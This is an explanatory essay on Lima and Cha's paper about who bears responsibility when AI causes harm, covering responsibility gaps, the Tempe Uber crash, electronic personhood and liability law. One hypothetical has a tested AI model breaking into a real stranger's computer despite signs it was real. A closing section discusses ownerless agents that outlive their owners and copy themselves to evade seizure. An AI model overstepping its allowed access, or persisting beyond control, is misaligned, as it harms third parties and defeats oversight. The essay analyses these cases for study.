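# Gabriel Lima and Meeyoung Cha's "Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders"

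## What is the paper, and what problem does it address?

*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020), by Gabriel Lima and Meeyoung Cha, is a four-page paper about who should be held responsible for the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes. The usual candidates are the people who build, sell and use the system. Lima and Cha ask whether the system itself could also be held responsible.

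Lima and Cha wrote the paper for the Fair and Responsible AI Workshop, held online in April 2020 as part of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Both are computer scientists who then worked in South Korea, Lima at the university KAIST and Cha at the Institute for Basic Science. Much of their joint work is about what ordinary people think of AI. In the same year they surveyed the public on rights for robots and on punishing AI systems that do harm, and the workshop paper is a conceptual companion to those surveys. Lima is now a doctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany and still studies public opinion about AI, including whether citizens agree with the European Union's AI Act.

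### What "Responsible AI" meant

"Responsible AI" is an approach in which everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI should consider its ethical and social consequences and answer for them. These people are the "stakeholders" of the title, though Lima and Cha mainly discuss developers, manufacturers and users. For the concept, they cite *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a textbook by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who describes it as being responsible for the power that AI brings. She holds that researchers, manufacturers, policymakers, users and anyone the systems affect all have some responsibility, though their responsibilities differ.

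The term "responsible AI" was loosely defined even then. In a review of Dignum's book, Yorke-Smith (2020) quotes several different definitions from it, along with Dignum's admission that the term covers many topics, from research policy to inclusion to forecasts of risk. The definitions all use "responsible" to describe people. In Dignum's words, responsible AI is "not about the characteristics of AI systems, but about our own ...".

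Official documents were no clearer about responsibility. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles for AI from companies, governments and other bodies, nearly nine in ten of which had appeared after 2016. Sixty of the 84 mentioned responsibility, accountability or something similar, but they rarely defined either word. They also disagreed about who was responsible, naming developers, designers, institutions or whole industries. On the question that interested Lima and Cha, Jobin and colleagues cite one document in favour of holding AI accountable in a human-like way and six that reserve final responsibility for humans.

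Lima and Cha write that the current discussion disregards the possibility of holding the AI itself responsible. This is too strong, because Dignum had considered the possibility and rejected it. Dignum raises the question on the first page of the book's opening chapter and answers on the second that an AI system is an artefact, a tool that people build for a purpose, so it can never be responsible. Where designers cannot foresee what a system will do, Dignum wants chains of responsibility that lead from its behaviour back to people. Dignum also dismisses legal personhood for AI, an idea the European Parliament had floated, as closer to science fiction than to science, because the companies and people who operate AI systems are already legal persons. Lima and Cha justify reopening the question by pointing to three "gaps" that other scholars had described, situations in which harm occurs but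 the people who would usually be held responsible do not fit.

### The three gaps

An invented case helps distinguish the gaps. A hospital leases a wheeled robot that carries linen and medicines between wards and learns its own routes. After some months, it learns to save time by speeding across a lobby that is usually empty in the evening. One evening, it knocks down a visitor in the lobby, and the visitor breaks a hip. The robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the staff followed the manual.

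The oldest of the three ideas comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. This principle makes it clear who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The maker passes control to the operator by providing a manual that explains what the machine will do. Someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

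A machine that goes on learning after delivery upsets this arrangement, because nobody can write down in advance what it will do. Matthias follows the loss of control through successive programming techniques:

- A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct every line.
- A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights, which its makers cannot read off as facts or rules. They can only feed it test cases and watch the output.
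- Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, can remove the boundary between training and use, so that some errors on the job become the price of having the machine at all.

Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or it can face a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible because nobody had enough control over them. In the hospital, the maker could not predict the dash across the lobby, and the staff had no reason to expect it.

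The size of this gap depends on which act we ask about. Matthias discusses a learning lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the danger. Similarly, nobody chose the hospital robot's collision, but somebody chose to sell, and somebody else chose to lease, a machine that would keep experimenting among frail people. Matthias's argument is strong for the single event but much weaker for the decision to put the machine there. It also deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, while much of Lima and Cha's paper is about separating them.

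Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, approach the problem from a legal perspective. They examine entities that act at a growing distance from the person behind them, whom they call the principal. Examples include an eBay pseudonym, an avatar in an online game, a software agent and a robot. This distance sometimes makes it unclear how the law applies. If a shopping program with a bug buys a camera above its price limit, it may be unclear whether the contract is void or the owner must pay and then pursue the programmer. At other times the law is clear but doesn't help, because tracing the principal would cost more than the damage or because the principal lives in another jurisdiction.

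This accountability gap would arise in the hospital example if the robot took its routes from a software agent that the hospital had hired online, from a seller who went by a user name and had since vanished. Even if the seller had been plainly careless, and so at fault, the visitor could not call them to account.

Lima and Cha mention the responsibility and accountability gaps together and give them the same causes, unpredictability and distance. That is fair, because the two overlap heavily. Koops and colleagues took the term "accountability gap" from a 2007 German dissertation by Matthias, whose word, *Verantwortungslücke*, could just as well be translated as "responsibility gap". They add the practical difficulty of connecting a machine's act to a person whom a court can reach.

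The third gap concerns punishment. Even if the hospital's insurer pays for the operation, the lost wages and the pain, the visitor's family may still want somebody to suffer for what happened. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher argues that when people see harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm, so people will look for culprits among robots and those who make them. But a robot lacks the mental capacities that culpability requires, and its makers neither intended the harm nor behaved recklessly, because they could not anticipate what the machine would learn. Any remaining blame is spread thinly over a large team. People then want to punish but have no appropriate target, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

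Danaher thinks compensating victims is the easier problem. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault (strict liability), make one party pay for what another did (vicarious liability), or compensate victims from a social insurance fund. None of these identifies a person who deserves punishment. Danaher admits that a strict retributivist, who believes in punishing people because they deserve it and only as much as they deserve, has no reason to object, since no guilty person has escaped. The danger is what frustrated people might do, such as settle on a scapegoat. Danaher does not go so far as to say that the gap urgently needs filling, whereas Lima and Cha treat it as one reason to consider holding AI responsible.

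So the gaps need different remedies. A public register of robots and their owners would help with the accountability gap but not the responsibility gap, since one can know everybody involved and still find that none of them had control. Even a generous compensation scheme would not narrow the retribution gap.

### Responsibility after the event

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of responsibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* calls retrospective and prospective. Lima and Cha call the first "backward-looking." It concerns something that has already happened, including who was at fault for an accident, who should pay, and who deserves punishment. Prospective, or forward-looking, responsibility is a duty about the future, such as an engineer's duty to test a hospital robot in a crowded lobby before anyone leases it.

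Lima and Cha deal only with the first. From a 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel and colleagues they take three backward-looking notions:

- Blameworthiness is being an appropriate target of blame for an act or omission.
- Accountability is being answerable for an outcome because one had the role of bringing it about or preventing it.
- Liability is the legal duty to remedy or compensate harm, with or without moral fault.

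Lima and Cha give the example of the first pedestrian death caused by an autonomous car. They hold that the car's safety operator was the main person to blame, while Uber, which owned the car, took on all the liability. They keep blame and liability separate because the two can fall on different parties after a single event.

Lima and Cha also limit themselves to wrongful acts and omissions with bad consequences, and leave out credit for good ones. They state both limits without much argument, but the limits suit the problem. All three gaps arise after something has gone wrong, and when a machine does well there is no injured visitor to compensate. The drawback is that Dignum's version of Responsible AI looks mostly forward, and its preface says that learning from failures matters more than assigning blame for them. When Lima and Cha fault Responsible AI for leaving out the machine, they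 are partly judging it on a backward-looking question that is not its main concern.

### The thesis

Lima and Cha accept most of what Dignum says about the nature of AI systems, including that they are not moral agents and do not understand what they do. They deny that this settles who may be responsible, because people assign responsibility and could assign it to a machine anyway. Legislators and courts could do so, since the law already imposes liability on parties who have done nothing morally wrong. The general public could too, since people may blame whatever caused a harm even if it fails philosophers' conditions for blame. In either case, the AI system would be held responsible alongside the human stakeholders, not in place of them. Lima and Cha write that society "might consider" assigning responsibility to AI systems, but they never say that it must.

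Lima and Cha write that holding AI responsible is "not a comprehensive solution", because it might close some of the gaps while raising new questions. One is what legal status an AI system should have, and another is how it would compensate anyone. For legal status, they discuss electronic legal personhood, which would let the system hold duties, and perhaps assets, in its own name.

In their conclusion, Lima and Cha make the bolder claim that the gaps cannot be solved solely by holding users and manufacturers responsible. Their sources give this only partial support. Koops and colleagues judged in 2010 that treating a computer agent as its owner's tool worked well enough for the time being, although they reported a majority view in the literature that limited personhood with strict liability would sooner or later be a good solution. Danaher thought that existing kinds of liability could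 deal with compensation, and that blaming the robot would be a mistake. If both are right, the case for making AI liable depends on how far the technology develops beyond what the law can treat as a tool, and any case for blaming AI has to rest on something other than whether it deserves blame.

The paper contains no new data; Lima and Cha cite their own survey for what the public wants. It does not divide responsibility into shares, so a reader cannot tell whether holding the robot responsible too would make its manufacturer less responsible. It treats lawmakers only as people who assign responsibility, not as people who might bear some. By contrast, when Dignum asks who is responsible for a parole decision or a refused mortgage, the answer includes the legislator who authorised the system, along with the developer, the data providers, the sensor makers and the user.

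## Who can be blamed or held accountable when an AI system causes harm?

Lima and Cha decide who is responsible for a harm by setting out conditions and asking who meets them. They take five conditions for blameworthiness from a 2018 article by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand. The party must be a moral agent that caused the harm, had the relevant knowledge, acted freely and did wrong. To be accountable, a party that has the role of bringing something about or preventing it needs only the capacity to act responsibly and a causal connection to what happened.

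| Notion | Condition | Developers, manufacturers and users | The AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Moral agency | Yes. A company is not a moral agent itself, but it is a group of people who are. | No. Scholars disagree about whether a machine could have moral values of its own. |
| Blame | Causality | Doubtful. A self-learning system may break the chain between a person's act and the harm. | Yes. It directly causes the harm. |
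| Blame | Knowledge | Doubtful. People cannot fully predict what such a system will do. | No. It does not understand its actions. |
| Blame | Freedom | Yes, except for children and people with a mental impairment. | No, because it is not a moral agent. |
| Blame | Wrongdoing | Yes, because Lima and Cha consider only wrongful acts. | No, because it is not a moral agent. |
| Accountability | Capacity to act responsibly | Yes in principle, though unpredictability may hinder them. | No. It does not grasp the moral consequences of its actions. |
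| Accountability | Causal connection | Harder to establish as systems become more autonomous and distributed. | Yes. |

The entry on human wrongdoing is an assumption. Lima and Cha consider only wrongful acts and infer that every stakeholder is "subject to wrongdoing", which does not show that any particular developer did wrong. The verdicts on AI all depend on the premise that an AI system is not a moral agent and does not understand what it does. Without that premise, most of the right-hand column would have to change.

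Lima and Cha say little about companies. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that most philosophers count institutions as moral agents, but it traces a company's moral agency back to its members. The difficulty with this approach is that a company's knowledge may be scattered among employees, so that no one person has all of it.

### The crash in Tempe

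The only real case Lima and Cha discuss is the death of Elaine Herzberg. An Uber test car struck her on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Lima and Cha put the blame mainly on the safety operator and all the liability on Uber, but the records show a less clear division. The most detailed record is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

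The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time the label changed, it dropped the record of her earlier movements. So it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency but, by design, held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. Then it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber's design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

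The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving. It had no safety division, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras that faced its operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones.

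Arizona allowed this testing on public roads with few conditions. A company did not have to apply for permission or show how it would manage the risks.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk with drugs in her system also contributed to the crash. By law, the NTSB determines causes and does not assign blame. Lima and Cha, who cite a 2019 news story headlined "mostly caused by human error", assume without argument that the person who mainly caused the crash is mainly to blame.

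Their claim about liability also needs qualifying. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, but Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, reported that the family's lawyer would not reveal the terms. Herzberg's daughter and widower sued the city of Tempe and the state on the first anniversary of her death, according to the Arizona broadcaster KTAR.

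Only the operator, Vasquez, was held criminally responsible. Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the evidence, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. In September 2020, five months after Lima and Cha presented their paper, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her conviction was for an "undesignated" felony. A court could reduce this to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

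### Who met the conditions?

Vasquez meets all five conditions for blame. She was a trained adult, her inattention helped cause the death, and she broke a rule Uber had taught her. Her best excuse is that she had limited freedom to stay attentive. The NTSB describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, and Uber had done little to prevent them.

The case against Uber is at least as strong, if a company can be blamed at all. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for jaywalkers, so the company knew about the hazard it had left out of its software. It also knew that some operators used their phones. Blaming individuals within Uber is harder, because whoever designed the one-second delay may not have known about the phones, and whoever cut the crews may not have known about the delay.

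Arizona fits the definition of accountability better than that of blame. Its role was to regulate the roads, it could have demanded a safety plan, and its failure to do so contributed to the crash. Lima and Cha do not include the state in their list of stakeholders.

The software meets only the causal condition, and even its causal role was mostly to do what Uber had designed it to do. Some misreadings of the sensor data may have been unpredictable, but people had chosen to delay the braking, discard the tracking record and ignore jaywalkers. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit anyone. The Tempe crash is therefore a poor example of a responsibility gap, because there were people to blame and any unpredictable errors by the software did not excuse them.

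A hypothetical case comes closer to a responsibility gap. Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can break into computers. The company tells the model that it is in a simulation, but someone has misconfigured the test and left it connected to the internet. The model breaks into a stranger's computer, continuing even after it comes across signs that the computer is real.

The people who ran the test did not mean to attack anyone. Their blameworthiness depends on whether they should have noticed the connection, but they are accountable in Lima and Cha's sense because keeping a test contained is part of running it. The model clearly meets the causal condition, but whether it meets the knowledge condition is harder to judge. Its instructions misled it, yet it also had evidence that they were wrong, and a person who dismissed such evidence would have only a weak excuse. Even so, handling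 evidence poorly does not make a model a moral agent.

### Can the machine supply what the people lack?

Lima and Cha's conclusion concerns cases in which the people involved do not meet the knowledge and causality conditions. They look beyond users and manufacturers because these people struggle to meet those conditions, whereas an AI system can easily meet the causality condition.

This doesn't follow, because a single party has to meet all the conditions. Suppose a robot injures someone because of something it learned that its developer could not have foreseen. The developer lacks the required knowledge, and the robot meets only the condition of having caused the injury, so neither is blameworthy, and considering them together doesn't produce a party who is. Similarly, if a contract needs an adult's signature, a child who signed it and an adult who didn't are not together a valid signatory.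 Treating the developer and the robot as a single group, like a company, wouldn't help either, since nobody in the group had the missing knowledge.

"Holding AI responsible" must therefore mean something other than finding it blameworthy. Lima and Cha have in mind giving the system a legal duty to pay for harm, or the public blaming it. Both go beyond naming the system as a cause, which investigators already do with brakes and bridges. They are decisions about how to treat a machine, and they need their own justification.

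### Is there a gap at all?

Such a decision is less necessary if people are responsible after all. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch in which people have strong intuitions that there is more responsibility than the leading theories can assign to anyone. Several critics think Matthias and others have overstated the mismatch. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues that designers choose whether gaps arise, since nothing forces them to build machines that nobody can answer for. Daniel Tigard argues that practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deploying something one cannot control is enough to make one responsible for what it does.

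*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, supports a view like Sætra's with an example. A driver who knows they have epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but is still responsible because they knowingly took the risk. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot predict a particular error but can foresee that the car might hit a cyclist, and has a duty to consider such dangers before using it. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility could remain if a harm was truly unforeseeable.

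The example of the driver with epilepsy is less convincing about blame. People condemn that driver because the risk was unreasonable. Careful drivers also know that cars sometimes kill, but few people would want to punish them for an unavoidable accident. If leasing a hospital robot is as reasonable as driving to work, the hospital is not to blame just because it knew that robots can hurt people.

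Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, offers a narrower rule for cases in which nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should fall mainly on people who voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. In the hospital robot case, these would probably be the managers who sold it for profit. Gong holds that in theory every gap contains at least one such person. That seems doubtful when a researcher gives a system away, unless a better reputation counts as a benefit. The rule also only recommends where to place responsibility, so it leaves open whether these people deserve blame or should just bear the cost.

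In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to walk away and call it bad luck. The child's parents can demand an explanation, even if the driver can only say that they took every care and failed. Kiener concludes that a person is morally answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against it.

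With AI, many people can meet this test at once. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds a car up when it mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions, and the owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and both people must answer for it. Kiener adds that one person can be fully responsible without being the only one, so holding another party responsible need not reduce anyone else's responsibility. That would remove one worry about holding the AI system responsible too, although Kiener's argument gives no reason to do so.

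Answerability is close to what Lima and Cha call accountability, since both combine a prior duty with a causal connection. If Kiener is right, developers and users can be accountable for harms they could not predict, which removes much of the doubt in the lower half of the table. But this doesn't make anyone blameworthy, just as the lorry driver owes the parents an answer even though there may be nobody to blame.

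Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that such disputes run several problems together. They distinguish four gaps:

- A culpability gap arises when people have legitimate excuses for a harm that an AI system helped to bring about.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis.
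- A public accountability gap arises when officials rely on systems, often from private companies, that citizens cannot scrutinise.
- An active responsibility gap arises when designers or users are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

The last of these describes Uber before the crash better than a lack of culprits does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines, because large bureaucracies have long spread decisions among so many people that each has an excuse. They think the gap matters because people who expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful. The Cambridge chapter replies that engineers can often repair a faulty system even when no one can be punished. Such repairs can prevent the same error from happening again, but they do less to encourage care before it first happens.

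Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are wary of what they call legal solutionism, the hope that new legal tools, such as electronic personhood, will solve the problem alone. Making a robot liable would not help a doctor explain a diagnosis or make an engineer more careful.

### The case for blaming AI anyway

Altehenger and Menges, in *The point of blaming AI systems*, give the argument that Lima and Cha's position needs. They ask what purposes blame serves and whether blaming a machine can serve them too. Their main example is a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, pedestrians can protest at how it treats them, show each other which rules they care about, and start a discussion of what went wrong. The car does not have to understand any of this. People condemn long-dead slaveholders for similar reasons, even though the slaveholders cannot hear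 them. Future systems might even learn from blame, and would not resent it or blame someone else in return.

Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh. They answer the objection that the car does not deserve blame by arguing that undeserved blame is normally wrong because it hurts the person blamed, and current AI systems plausibly cannot be hurt. One reason against blaming the machine is that it may let the real culprit escape blame, and they concede that people should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. In other cases there is no human culprit, or the culprit is absent when a victim needs someone to take their side.

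This defence fits badly with Lima and Cha's own reasoning. They expect people to blame AI because people want retribution. Altehenger and Menges think retribution is the one function of blame that a machine cannot serve, and they see no value in it anyway. Some of Altehenger and Menges's examples also stretch the idea of blame. They count it as blame when users stop relying on a system that has failed and order a new one, but people do the same with a faulty dishwasher.

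In most of the remaining examples, a company would be a better target for blame. Blaming either the car in Tempe or Uber might have expressed solidarity with Herzberg's family, but only Uber could respond by putting a second person back in its cars, as it later did. The argument is strongest for harms with no human culprit, which critics of the responsibility gap think are rare.

### Does AI understand what it does?

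Most philosophers still share Lima and Cha's view that AI systems are not moral agents, but lack of understanding is only one of their reasons. Porter and colleagues report that others cite a lack of sentience, consciousness, or the capacity to act for one's own reasons. Porter and colleagues themselves argue that an AI system cannot choose to act differently than it does. The Cambridge chapter argues that AI systems lack sensation, so praise and punishment cannot affect them and there is no point in holding them responsible. Someone who believes that AI systems understand their actions could therefore still deny that the systems are blameworthy.

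Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems have something like beliefs and goals, but doubt that a language model such as ChatGPT can explain or justify its decisions. If they are right about the beliefs and goals, the premise that such a system has no grasp of what it is doing is too strong. However, accountability in Lima and Cha's sense depends on whether the system also grasps why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong.

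If future AI systems could also suffer from blame, they would be closer to being able to deserve it. But Altehenger and Menges's main defense of blaming them when they don't deserve it would then fail, because it depends on blame not harming them.

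## Could an AI system be made legally liable?

Of the three notions of responsibility, Lima and Cha find liability the most open to AI, because a party can owe compensation without understanding what it did or deserving blame for it. In a resolution on robots, the European Parliament (2017) said that strict liability requires proof only that damage occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. The hospital visitor would have to prove that the robot broke their hip, but not that its maker or the hospital did anything wrong.

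Strict liability removes the need for fault, but it doesn't explain why the machine should pay. Those who now pay without fault are people and companies, such as the owner of a dangerous animal. Kate Darling, an expert in robot ethics, told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, yet nobody holds the cat legally responsible. Lima and Cha therefore need another reason to make an AI system liable, and the one they give concerns innovation.

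### Would it help innovation?

Companies often pay for the harm their AI systems cause. Uber did so after the Tempe crash, and Volvo has promised to accept full liability for its self-driving cars. Lima and Cha write that this practice might make systems safer in the short term but could hurt innovation and adoption in the long run. They take the claim from a 2018 book by the lawyer Jacob Turner and offer no data for it.

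Volvo's promise is slight evidence against the claim, since at least one manufacturer thought it could accept liability and still develop the technology. But a large carmaker can absorb losses that would ruin a start-up. Insurance can reduce that difference. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), insurance lets firms too small to cover their own losses make uncertain investments in AI. But insurers may not offer affordable cover for new kinds of harm, because they have few past claims from which to set a price.

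The claim also has a logical problem. An AI system has only the money that people give it or let it keep from its earnings. If its makers and owners must give it enough to cover all damages, they bear roughly the same cost as if they were liable themselves. They save money mainly when the system cannot pay in full, and then the victim bears the rest of the loss. A cap on losses might still encourage investment, as limited liability does for shareholders, but Lima and Cha do not argue that victims should share the cost of innovation.

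### What electronic personhood would require

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. It need not be human or conscious. Companies are legal persons, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) adds temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, has little doubt that a state could add AI systems to the list. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law has so far classed AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on their status. Legislators would have to change that status before an injured person could get damages from the system itself.

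An AI system held liable would need a way to pay. Lima and Cha mention two options: the system could hold its own assets, an idea they take from Turner, or it could be insured, an idea they take from the American law professor David Vladeck. The public tends to oppose letting AI hold assets, so insurance may be politically easier. In one version, a self-driving car would hold its own insurance policy. Its manufacturer, suppliers and buyer would contribute to the premium, and a switch would disable the car if the policy lapsed.

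The European Parliament gave the idea its best-known wording in February 2017. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider creating a legal status "in the long run" for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Electronic personhood was the last of six options listed in the European Parliament's resolution. The others included compulsory insurance for producers or owners, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The resolution also stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and that a trainer should bear more responsibility the more autonomous the robot was and the longer its training. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux,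 the politician who led the work, said she wanted to start a discussion and was not presenting electronic personhood as the best solution.

The option nevertheless provoked an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. Gizmodo counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics, and the RENFORCE Blog (2018) reported 257 by 8 June. Euronews (2018) quoted them as saying the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

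The signatories thought that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and so had assumed too quickly that nobody could prove who was liable for a learning machine. They also argued that neither existing model of personhood would fit. If robots were persons in the way humans are, they would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay. If they were persons in the way companies are, humans would have to represent and direct them.

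The argument about human rights is weak, because the Parliament proposed only a duty to pay for damage, and legislators can grant some legal capacities without the rest. The comparison with companies raises a more serious difficulty, because somebody has to receive the court papers, instruct a lawyer and keep enough money in the account, and a robot may have nobody with a reason to do so.

### The liability shield

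The best-known objection comes from Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, in a 2017 article that Lima and Cha cite but do not answer. They argue that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could give a risky task to an AI system, collect the profits, and tell anyone the system injured to sue the system.

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot that is a legal person and holds $20,000 injures a cyclist, and a court awards $100,000 in damages. If the robot alone is liable, the cyclist receives only $20,000, and the manufacturer owes nothing, even if it earned millions from selling such robots. The outcome changes if the law requires insurance or makes the manufacturer jointly liable, meaning the cyclist can demand the full amount from either the robot or the manufacturer.

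| Arrangement | The cyclist receives | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| The robot alone is liable | $20,000 | The robot |
| The robot alone is liable and has $50,000 of insurance | $70,000 | The insurer pays $50,000 and the robot $20,000 |
| The robot alone is liable and has $100,000 of insurance | $100,000 | The insurer |
| The robot and a solvent manufacturer are jointly liable | $100,000 | The manufacturer pays at least $80,000 |

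Both remedies protect the cyclist, but neither requires the robot to be a legal person. The Parliament's insurance option would have required producers or owners to buy the policy, just as car owners do. Under joint liability, the manufacturer covers the shortfall, so the robot's $20,000 helps the cyclist only if the manufacturer is bankrupt or has disappeared. An insured manufacturer also has less reason to be careful, unless the insurer charges more for dangerous robots.

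Courts can sometimes make the people who control a legal person pay what it owes, which lawyers call piercing the veil. They do this rarely, and they may have no rule for doing it to a new kind of legal person. In the 1980s, the International Tin Council, an organisation through which states tried to control the price of tin, ran out of money when the price collapsed. Its creditors sued the member states in England and lost, because their contracts were with the council. Piercing the veil also requires somebody who controls the legal person, and an AI system still running after its owner is gone may have nobody in control.

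### What lawmakers chose

Lawmakers have so far kept liability with people and companies. In October 2020, the European Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic persons, resolving that AI systems did not need legal personality because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems.

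Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, attributes the 2017 proposal's failure to practical faults. The proposal had no clear test for which robots would qualify, few safeguards against its use as a liability shield, and little detail on how the status would work. Industry opposed it because of the legal uncertainty.

The Commission tried a different approach in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue a person or company at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

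The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

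These rules would help the visitor in the hospital example. The robot's maker could not defend itself just by showing that the robot worked properly when it left the factory, because the court would also consider the robot's ability to learn. The maker could still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. If the defence succeeds, something like Matthias's responsibility gap remains in compensation law.

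In the United States, Colorado's 2026 rule covers how AI developers and deployers share fault. Other states have excluded AI from personhood. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites statutes from Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024), and quotes Idaho's provision that AI "shall not be granted personhood".

### Agents without owners

The case for personhood has since shifted from robots to software agents that might have no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it harms someone. Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so it could make such an agent answerable in court without giving it a vote or deciding whether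 it is conscious.

Their main precedent is maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship itself. If nobody defends the ship, the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. In the same way, a court could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

Alexander and colleagues reply that suing a ship gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without making the ship a person. American courts have heard cases against casks of wine on the same basis. If that is right, a court could seize an ownerless agent's funds while still treating the agent as an object. The precedent supports the remedy Leibo and colleagues want, but it doesn't show that the agent needs to be called a person. They might answer that the label matters little to them as long as the court has something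 to seize.

Software is also much harder to seize than a ship, because it can copy itself. Leibo and colleagues recognise this, and compare a cloned agent to a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under a new name. They suggest that agents should have to register before doing business and put up capital or insurance, which they would lose if they caused harm. The companies that supply the underlying AI models would check each agent's registration and refuse to serve those under sanction. But those companies are few, identifiable and already legal persons, so a government could instead order them to refuse service to any agent without a responsible human sponsor.

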